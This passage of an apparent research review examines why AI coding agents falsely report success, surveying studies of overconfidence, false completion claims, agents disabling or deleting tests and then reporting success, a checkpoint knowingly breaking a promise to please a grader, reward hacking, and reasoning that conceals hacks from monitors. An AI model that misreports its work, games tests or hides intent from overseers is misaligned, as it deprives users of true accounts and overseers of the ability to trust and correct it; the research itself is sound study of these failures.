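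The judges' errors favoured confident agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended with confident language 0.27 to 0.36 closer to success than runs that admitted failure. These were different runs, so the agents' work may also have differed. A small additional test is more informative because it held the work fixed. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success, judges and classifiers both reversed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

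False claims had about the same advantage in the earlier invented example of a grader that reads reports. Reinforcement learning with a grader like Advani's judges would therefore encourage false claims. It is unclear whether developers train with graders that are this easy to fool. They may use stronger models, run tests alongside the grader or check the state of the system directly.

Advani also found that agents on AppWorld recorded success in 88.2% of failed runs on the easiest tasks but only 70.1% on the hardest. This pattern fits poor self-assessment better, because agents that claimed success mainly to cover up known failures would have no obvious reason to do it more on easy tasks. More likely, an agent that fails an easy task has often missed some detail without noticing, whereas failure on a hard task tends to come with errors it can see.

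The other finding is that only 3% of failures ended in a false claim on tau2-bench's telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer can also inspect and change the state of the device. A customer who reports that the phone still doesn't work gives the agent information it lacked, which would prevent sincere mistakes. But the agent may also have learned not to make claims that the customer can immediately refute. Advani doesn't conclude that the customer's access to the device caused the lower rate, since telecom is the only domain with such access and differs from the others in many ways.

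### Errors in one direction

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents build, extend or improve other agents according to a customer's written requirements. The paper compares 61 final reports with the agents' actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents had received. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This pattern at first seems to rule out honest confusion.

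Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if something in the record contradicted what the agent wrote. A product's later failure on hidden tests was not enough by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 said its research agent was validated and all citations resolved, one round after it received scores of 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and feedback that no citations matched.

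If an agent's errors had nothing to do with whether it was reporting good or bad news, the chance that all nine would fall among the 40 positive reports is

$$\binom{40}{9} \Big/ \binom{61}{9} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6%. (This treats the reports as independent, which is generous, because only five models wrote them.) So it's unlikely that the errors were spread at random over the reports.

This is weaker evidence against honest confusion than it looks, because the agents hardly ever succeeded. The 50 attempts to build a new agent averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on the hidden tests, and only three scored above 50. An agent can't falsely report failure unless it has succeeded. Suppose that 2 of 61 runs succeed, and that agents misjudge 20% of their successes and 20% of their failures. On average, they would make about 12 false claims of success and 0.4 false reports of failure, so they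 would look biased towards claiming success even though they misjudge both outcomes at the same rate.

The strict counting rule leaves slightly more room for false bad news than this example does, because an agent could understate its results on the practice cases, where several runs scored 90 or more. One of the nine contradicted reports contains such an error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but its record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. In the same report, the agent left out four tasks where its changes had made results worse. This looks more like careless record-keeping than a consistent effort to impress.

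At least one other misstatement may also have been an honest mistake. GPT-5.5 described improvements from a late version of its program, but the version delivered under the benchmark's rules was an earlier one without them. The agent could have thought its last version was the one delivered.

If agents reported failure as success much more often than they reported success as failure, that would rule out unbiased ignorance, but not the biases described earlier, such as checks that tend to pass or a rule of stopping at the first good result. None of the four benchmarks measures both rates well. Guo and colleagues use tasks that agents can't complete, and Advani analyses reporting only in failed runs, so neither measures the second rate. Smyth and colleagues labelled 366 reviews as complete without having the judge read what the agents said about them. If some of those agents wrote that they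 had skipped files when they hadn't, it would be more plausible that agents falsely claimed full coverage because they lost count.

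## Tests of whether agents know their claims are false

To find out whether agents know their claims are false, researchers have asked them how likely a piece of work is to be correct, questioned them after a report, and read the reasoning they wrote before it. Agents are poor judges of whether code works, so many of their false claims about outcomes are probably sincere. They know much more about what they did, and some have written in their reasoning that a claim was untrue and then made it.

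### Confidence in finished code

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code bases. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each proposed change and estimated how likely it was to be correct. The reviewer could read and search the changed code but couldn't run it. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but its reviewers gave its changes an average 73% chance of being correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% against an average estimate of 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% against 61%.

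When an agent praises its own patch in a final report, it could be misjudging the patch or covering up a failure. The reviewers had done no work, so their overconfidence can't come from covering up a failure. Training could still explain it, because a model that has learned to write favourably about code, from people's write-ups or from raters, might also do so when reviewing.

A reviewer might also favour patches by its own model because they resemble what it would have written. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches more likely to succeed. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT's patches passed more often in the main experiment, so both reviewers may have rated them higher because they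 were better, or at least looked better. All four averages were far above the success rates in the main experiment, so self-preference can't be the main source of the overconfidence.

A reviewer's estimates can be too high overall, which is poor calibration, or fail to separate good patches from bad ones, which is poor discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues measured discrimination by AUROC, here the chance that a correct patch gets a higher estimate than a faulty one. The reviewers scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. With only 100 tasks, none of these scores is clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

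For calibration, they used the expected calibration error. This sorts the estimates into bands $b$, takes the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each band, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{estimate}_b - \text{success rate}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of estimates in the band and $N$ is the total. A reviewer that gave every GPT patch 73% would have an error of 0.38, and the real reviewers had 0.42. A reviewer that gave every patch 35% would have an error of zero, but it would know nothing about which patches worked.

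| Model | Tasks solved | Standard review: prediction | AUROC | Calibration error | Bug-seeking review: prediction | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The reviewers were also overconfident about failures more often than they were underconfident about successes. Across all of the study's methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates for successful ones were below 30%. The rarity of success can't explain this imbalance, as it could for the one-sided errors in AgentSWE, because each percentage is a share of its own group. High estimates overall could still produce it. A reviewer that gave every patch 75% would be overconfident about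 every failure and never underconfident about a success, even if it had noticed no faults. The imbalance therefore doesn't show that reviewers saw the faults and played them down.

Seeing the patch didn't clearly help the models judge whether it would work. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate before any work began, AUROC was slightly higher for all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64) than in the standard review, although the differences could be due to chance. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact names used by the underlying browser engine would be hard to find. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The patch had filled in the uncertain details with plausible ones, and the reviewer apparently no longer counted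 them as a risk.

Evaluators that saw a run in progress became less confident as it went on. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimated chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. Estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which runs would fail. Reviewers that saw only the finished patch gave an average estimate of 61%. The two groups had different information, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that confidence depends on how finished the work looks, and agents write their final reports when the work looks finished.

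The weakness that lets an agent believe its own false claims could also lead a grader to reward them, which matters for the reward explanation. In the standard review, 72% of estimates for faulty patches were at least 70%. A developer who used such a reviewer as a grader and accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would therefore reward most of the faulty ones.

### What changes when reviewers look for bugs

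In another version of the review, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to search for bugs and gaps before giving an estimate. Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points, and the share of failures that received an estimate of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%.

When most patches fail, lower estimates are automatically better calibrated, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the reviewers got better at telling correct patches from faulty ones. GPT-5.2-Codex apparently didn't, since its estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on faulty ones, and its AUROC didn't improve. A simple formula that rescaled the standard estimates to fit the known results cut the calibration error to 0.01, far below the 0.30 achieved by the search for bugs. With that correction, an agent could accurately report that about a third of its patches work, but it still couldn't identify which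 ones.

For the other two models, estimates fell further on faulty patches than on correct ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). Neither difference is statistically significant, but one case shows how looking for bugs could produce a real gain. A faulty patch for the Open Library website added an identifier to the list of fields that a search returns. The standard reviewer gave this small, tidy change 85%. The bug-seeking reviewer gave it 25% because it kept reading and found that a later function would drop the field from the output.

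The standard reviewer didn't know about the fault, but it could have found it, since both reviewers could read the same files. Bug-seeking reviews averaged 23.4 steps and standard reviews 12.7, so the benefit may come from reading more code rather than from being more suspicious. A coding agent that stops checking once its work looks right could sincerely make a false claim even when the evidence against it is in files the agent could easily have read.

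### Agents judging their own work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models that had the record of their own work, and so had more information than a reviewer that can't run code. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After each tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution.

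All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after the first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models did pick up some useful evidence as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their ability to distinguish the two first improved, then declined as confidence on the failures caught up. When Barkan and colleagues asked the models to reflect on the submitted answer, several Sonnet models became significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures. The record must have contained information that the models had not used in the last estimates they made while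 working.

A model's stated estimates of its success might also be higher than those implied by its choices. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They picked the jobs so that the model could do half of them, and told it the result of each job it took. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the jobs, even though its stated confidence fell only a little.

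Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but the choices would look much the same if the model's private estimate were lower than the one it stated. In that case, some of the overconfidence would appear only in the stated estimates. But those estimates strongly predicted which jobs the models accepted, so the models acted on at least some of their excessive confidence, even where it cost them (imaginary) money.

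The problem persists in newer models. In additional tests for *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished implementations without saying who wrote them. The models were right 53% of the time. In the main experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests on one code base while hidden tests checked each result. The agents submitted a request as complete once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

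Cuadron and Gupta also told agents that verification had failed and let them make one repair. With no further information, agents fixed only a tenth to a third of their mistakes. When the message named the failing test, they fixed a quarter to a half. Naming the test didn't make the agents more skilled, so without it they had been unable to locate at least some of the mistakes they failed to fix. An agent that had knowingly submitted broken code should often have known where to look.

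How well an agent spots a mistake depends heavily on where the mistake is. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a small study, gave agents a finished code reorganisation with one behavioural check removed, plus the log of the session that had supposedly written it and signed it off. When the work had only moved code to new files, the log showed the old and new versions side by side, and agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. On a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions and often signed the work off as complete. Size alone may not explain the gap, because agents restored the check in all 11 sessions on another rewrite, which kept each old check as one matching rule. The study didn't isolate the cause, but the pattern suggests that agents compare text well but struggle to work out how code behaves.

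Models' token probabilities also provide some evidence. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the probabilities that open code models gave to the tokens they wrote in correct and incorrect programs. CodeLlama's average was 0.962 for correct programs and 0.956 for incorrect ones. The gap was wider among the tenth of tokens with the lowest probabilities (0.703 against 0.651), so there was a weak sign of error at particular points. A habit of pleasing the reader can't inflate these figures, but they measure how predictable the text was, which is only loosely related to whether the program works. The problems were also short, and the models are old.

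Ignorance is therefore a real and probably common cause of false claims about outcomes. An agent that writes "the bug is fixed" after its own tests pass often has no clear sign that the statement is false. The exceptions are claims that contradict a result the agent has already seen. For example, one round after its research agent scored 5 out of 100, Qwen3.6 reported that the agent was validated. Ignorance also does not explain the confident wording, since agents that can barely tell good patches from bad ones have no basis for predicting 73% success.

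### What an admission shows

Agents seem to know far better whether they did everything the user asked. In the Redwood Research essay, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had reported large tasks as finished, but when Greenblatt asked, they usually admitted at once that they hadn't completed the full instructions. The missing parts were usually the harder ones or those the model was more likely to get wrong. This is Greenblatt's experience with two models, and the essay gives no counts.

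The answer shows that the model could work out from its record that something was missing, but the model may not have done so when it wrote the report. Each reply is a new computation on a longer prompt, and the question directs the model to compare the instructions with the work, which it might never have done otherwise. The Sonnet models that judged their submissions more accurately on reflection show a milder form of the same effect.

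Asking an agent whether its work is complete could also prompt it to say "no" when the work is complete. A user who asks this probably suspects that something is unfinished, and Greenblatt found the models very responsive to such hints. Greenblatt doesn't report how the models answered when they had finished, which affects how much a "no" reveals. Suppose that half of all runs are incomplete and that the agent says "no" after 90% of those. If it also says "no" after 5% of complete runs, about 95% of its "no" answers are correct. If it says "no" after 60% of complete runs, only 60% are correct. An answer that named the missing part would be more convincing than a bare "no", because a model that was only agreeing with the user would still have to name something that was actually missing.

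Yang and colleagues' taxonomy gives a more direct reason for caution, because it consists of errors that agents admitted after a user objected. In several of these cases the agent had probably been sincere. In the case of the missing database tables, for example, the user reported the same errors again, which gave the agent new evidence. An admission made after seeing new evidence doesn't show what the agent knew earlier. Answers to Greenblatt's question are better evidence because the question contains no new facts about the work.

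Models do not always back down when challenged. When the pre-release version of o3 that Transluce tested was questioned about a Python session it had invented, it invented further details. Whatever shapes an agent's first report may also shape its answer to a follow-up question, so an agent that stands by its claim may still know that the claim is false.

Greenblatt also observed that the reports sometimes had a limitations section that mentioned missing work but didn't make clear that the model had skipped part of the task or had used an approach it knew didn't work. In those cases, the model can't have overlooked the missing work when it wrote the report, because the report mentioned it, but the emphasis was still misleading.

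Greenblatt nevertheless doubts that the models were deliberately deceiving anyone, and suspects "subconscious" drives combined with motivated reasoning. Greenblatt also raises the possibility that the model as a whole has information that isn't available to its "persona", the assistant character it presents to the user. It is hard to say what would count as evidence for this. If the persona can produce the information as soon as somebody asks, there is little practical difference between the model having it and the persona having it.

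Smyth and colleagues did not question the agents in OverclaimBench after their reviews, partly because questioning might have revealed that they were being tested. The benchmark still offers indirect evidence of whether agents know their claims are false. Claude Opus 5, for example, admitted leaving files unread in 25 incomplete reviews and claimed full coverage in another 36. The admissions show that the model can notice unread files, although this may be easier in some tasks than in others.

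### Reasoning that contradicts the report

Reasoning written before the report avoids the problem with follow-up questions, because nobody has challenged the agent yet. Halstead and Westover, for example, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a short Python program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427. They told it to carry out every step exactly as written, then say whether it had skipped any. The smallest prime factor is 1861, so the program tries 1,859 other numbers first. According to the summary of its reasoning, o3-mini made some quick checks, recognised that it had skipped steps, and decided to tell the user that it hadn't.

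Halstead and Westover chose this example because the admission was so blatant, but they report that the prompt often produced the same false assurance. The program contained a comment suggesting that the number was prime. When they removed the comment, o3-mini still wrongly concluded in almost every case that the number was prime, but it was much less likely to claim that it had followed every step.

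The answer and the assurance therefore seem to have different causes. The model probably believed the answer, which is an outcome claim. The assurance is an action claim, and in the published example the model's own reasoning contradicted it. Halstead and Westover suggest that the comment made the model more confident that the full procedure would have given the same answer, so a false account of the procedure seemed less likely to have bad consequences for it. A coding agent that is sure its fix works might likewise write "all tests pass" without running them, in which case overconfidence about the outcome would lead to a false claim about its actions.

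Halstead and Westover discuss a weakness in the test. A sensible user wouldn't ask a chatbot to try well over a thousand divisors by hand, so a model might treat the request as an invitation to play along. If so, it could give the false assurance without having any general willingness to deceive.

They also compared two earlier models, o1-preview and o1, on variants of the prompt, with 30 answers per model for each variant. Over four of the variants, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the procedure in 58 of 120 answers and admitted that it hadn't in 41. o1 falsely claimed it in 114 and admitted it hadn't in 3. On a fifth variant, o1 again made more false claims than o1-preview (9 against 3) and fewer admissions (0 against 19), although the o1-preview counts for that variant add up to 31 instead of 30.

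Halstead and Westover connect the difference to a stage of reinforcement learning that they say o1 went through and o1-preview did not. In that stage, a model graded o1's answers without seeing its reasoning, so the grader could not always catch a false description of how o1 had reached an answer. This fits the reward explanation, but o1's training may also have differed in other ways. The counts also cover only what the models told the user, so we can't tell from them how many of o1's 114 false claims followed reasoning that acknowledged the truth.

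Similar cases occur in ordinary coding sessions, without the absurd request. The agent that deleted a failing test had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before announcing that the tests were converted. Zhang also reports severe cases in which agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. In such cases, the relevant fact appeared in the agent's own reasoning shortly before its report, which rules out forgetting unless the harness had removed that reasoning from the prompt in between.

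None of this evidence shows how often agents know their claims are false, because researchers selected the published cases for their revealing reasoning, and most SWE-chat sessions don't include reasoning at all. An omission from the reasoning is also ambiguous. An agent that never mentions a skipped file may not have noticed it, or may have left it out of both its reasoning and its report.

### Looking inside the model

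Researchers could in principle examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes, instead of relying on its words. Developers already monitor activations for other purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of two GPT-5.6 models in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. Developers also count false success claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. These counts don't show whether the models knew their claims were false.

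A classifier for knowingly false reports would be harder to build than one for dangerous topics. Researchers would need to train it on false claims labeled by whether the model believed them, and they have no independent way to assign those labels. They could use claims about the agent's actions that the transcript contradicts, but the classifier might then learn only to detect contradicting evidence in the prompt. Follow-up questions have the same problem, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the report. A stronger test would be to change the relevant activations and check whether the claim changes.

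When agents make false claims about their own actions, the evidence so far that they have access to the truth is stronger than the evidence that they intend to deceive. An agent has the record of its actions in its context unless the harness has shortened the history or a subagent did the work. It can often answer correctly when asked, and in a few documented cases it stated the truth in its reasoning before reporting the opposite. Poor self-assessment can't explain those cases and is unlikely to explain most other false claims about actions. Habits learned from rewards, preferences or imitation could each explain why the agent doesn't use information it already has.

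## Experiments that change training or beliefs about the grader

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from finished models, whose training only their developers could vary. A few experiments vary a model's training or change what it believes about its grader. They measure behaviour related to false success claims, such as breaking a promise or inserting praise into an answer, but none counts such claims in ordinary coding work. How much they show about coding agents' final reports depends on how similar the behaviours are.

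### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may report honestly because its developers want honesty or because it expects graders to reward honesty. Both motives lead to the same behavior as long as graders do reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the motives apart by changing what the model believes graders reward.

A language model wrote news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents set in a world where some claim about the grader is true, with about 4,600 documents for each version of the world. The model under study was then trained to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so that the model under study could not simply copy the behaviour.

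Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

Changing beliefs about the grader alone didn't work either. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues used versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please a particular authority. These models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One version, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that graders reward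 honesty may infer that users want honesty too, and become more honest for the users' sake.

Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained two copies of a model. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers some behaviour $f$ and another authority $D$, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

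$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the developer, and about zero if it is affected by neither. The model can no longer infer the grader's wishes from the developer's, or the reverse, because the two disagree in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in most comparisons, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards graders.

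They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. If the later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

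The increase was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on a set of multi-step programming exercises, which are closer to what coding agents do. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the exercises may trigger less reward-seeking, or that models may recall the documents less often during the exercises.

### Keeping a promise or finishing the task

The experiment closest to false reporting tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. Højmark and colleagues then gave each copy of the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool. The model could keep the promise or break it to complete the task.

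| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher when the grader rewarded completion than when it rewarded honesty, while the early checkpoint's were only about twice as high.

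The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion barely affected it. Nearly all of the difference came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the checkpoint already behaved as if graders rewarded completion, so only the opposite claim changed its behavior much.

On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. This side effect can't easily explain the 78-point gap, since both sets discuss honesty, but it does make 9% a poor estimate of what a more honest grader would achieve in real training.

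The early checkpoint's original rate must have been well above 40%, because both sets of documents lowered it. The model therefore already broke promises often, and the later reinforcement learning mainly made this behavior depend on the grader. The early behavior could have come from imitation, demonstrations or earlier reinforcement learning.

In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any deception as a failure. It considered admitting that it couldn't do the task honestly, but reasoned that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down. It wrote "This is explicit deception", made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user. That silence resembles a misleading final report, and the model clearly knew what it was hiding. But Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, and the table's rates measure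 how often the model broke its promise, not what it told the user afterwards.

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. This test is closer to false reporting because falsifying the reports means writing false figures, although the figures don't describe the model's own work.

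Poor self-assessment can't explain these results, because both copies of a checkpoint were equally able to tell what they had promised and which tool they had used. A fixed habit of announcing success, copied from people's write-ups, shouldn't depend on a grader's preferences. We would expect these results from reward-seeking.

It is less clear whether reward-seeking causes many false success claims. In both tests the model had to choose between honesty and finishing the task, whereas a coding agent can do as much as possible and then say what is missing. Safety training might have reduced the effect, but the checkpoints had none, and all of them came from a single training run. In the honesty test, Højmark and colleagues set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership. They didn't repeat the comparison between two other authorities that had made the style results convincing, so the late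 checkpoint might have become more responsive to any authority's views on honesty. The style results make this unlikely but don't rule it out.

Reading the models' reasoning would have led to a different conclusion. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

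### From gaming tests to pleasing graders

Test-gaming can spread to an agent's reports only if the agent learns something broader than the trick itself. Højmark and colleagues tested for a broader tendency in two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Unit tests determined the reward, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

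After this training, the models also paid more attention to a grader's taste in code, measured by whether they built Python lists in the style the grader preferred. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b at least seems to have learned to satisfy graders in general. The change may have been much smaller in Kimi K2.5 partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which have no obvious authority over another company's model.

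An agent with such a general tendency might well write reports to suit a grader. But Højmark and colleagues measured only coding style here. Adapting style to please a grader harms nobody, and a model could do that and still refuse to lie to please one.

Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those they trained on. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the exploit is acceptable. The exploit itself stays the same, so if this prompt reduces the later misbehaviour, the misbehaviour must spread partly because the model learned that it was doing something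 its developers didn't want.

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Fable 5's activations distinguish training tasks that are easy to game from those that are hard to game, and this distinction grows during training. When Anthropic altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This result concerns behaviour in training, so it's still unclear whether the same intervention would change what the model reports to a user.

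### Rewards that act on the model's words

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a case in which training taught a model to write false assurances of success. The Qwen Team was training the model to simulate computer environments by predicting what a terminal, website or other tool would return when given a command. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities, including factuality and realism.

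During reinforcement learning, the simulator began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The judge's scores rose without any gain in accuracy. A grader that reads reports could teach an agent to overclaim in the same way, although the text here was a simulated tool result rather than a report.

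The Qwen Team also had a program check some of the predictions, and combined the two scores at a ratio of nine to one. If the ratio is a weighting within each reward, the reward is

$$R = 0.9 \times 5\bar{s} + 0.1 \times 25v$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the judge's average score, and $v$ is 1 if the program accepts the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that an inserted phrase makes the program reject a prediction it would otherwise have accepted. This costs 2.5 points, so the phrase pays only if it raises the judge's average score by more than $2.5/4.5 \approx 0.56$. That would be a lot for one sentence, so even a small weight on a real check can remove much of the incentive. But only a subset of the tasks had such a program, and on the others the phrase paid if it raised the judge's score at all.

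The team therefore also made the judge require an exact match for content that has only one correct form, so that praise could not raise the score. It also gave the judge only the prediction, without the simulator's reasoning, which could contain praise too. The Qwen Team gives examples of the behaviour but no rates, so it isn't clear how common it was or how much each change helped.

Developers also use simulators of this kind to train other agents, which creates a second problem. If the simulator returns a success message for an operation that would have failed with the real tool, an agent trained in it could learn to trust weak evidence of success. Its later false claims would then be sincere, even though they originated in another model's reward hacking.

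Self-praise sways some judges but not others. Yang and colleagues mention SALMON, an earlier assistant that learned to append evaluations calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against self-evaluation. But they also cite tests in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model. Praise may work mainly when it accompanies something that looks like a real answer. A coding agent's false report usually accompanies such work, since the agent has normally edited some files and run some commands.

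*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

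The penalty didn't reduce the shortcuts. Solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and acknowledged hacks falling from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terminology is much larger than the drop in acknowledged hacks, so the model may often have continued to mention its hacks but said less about them.

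Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other run, rather than some other effect of training.

The same thing could happen to final reports if a grader penalizes the shortcuts an agent admits but misses many of those it doesn't admit. Reports differ in that they are written for a reader, and developers may train honesty in them separately. But graders are supposed to read reports, so this kind of pressure could arise without an accident.

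The accident also weakens some of the evidence about what agents know. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar incidents at Anthropic. It argues that training against the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, because the reasoning no longer mentions the intention. Many of the recorded coding sessions come from Claude models. If a Claude model's reasoning mentions a deleted test, that is still good evidence that the model knew about the deletion, but the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that it didn't know.

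Redwood Research adds that developers may start training later models on the reasoning of affected ones, and the later models could then inherit the habit of leaving things out. A developer who examined only a later model's rewards would find nothing wrong, because the model would have learned the habit by imitation.

### Training on human approval

The experiments on preference training are older and used much weaker models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic and could mislead people. But in the part of that study with human participants, the prompt explicitly told the model to deceive them, so the study did not show whether ordinary preference training would teach a model to mislead people without such an instruction.

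Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators judged each model's work from before and after reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could write tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues had reliable answer keys, so they could compare what the evaluators approved with what was correct.

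| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

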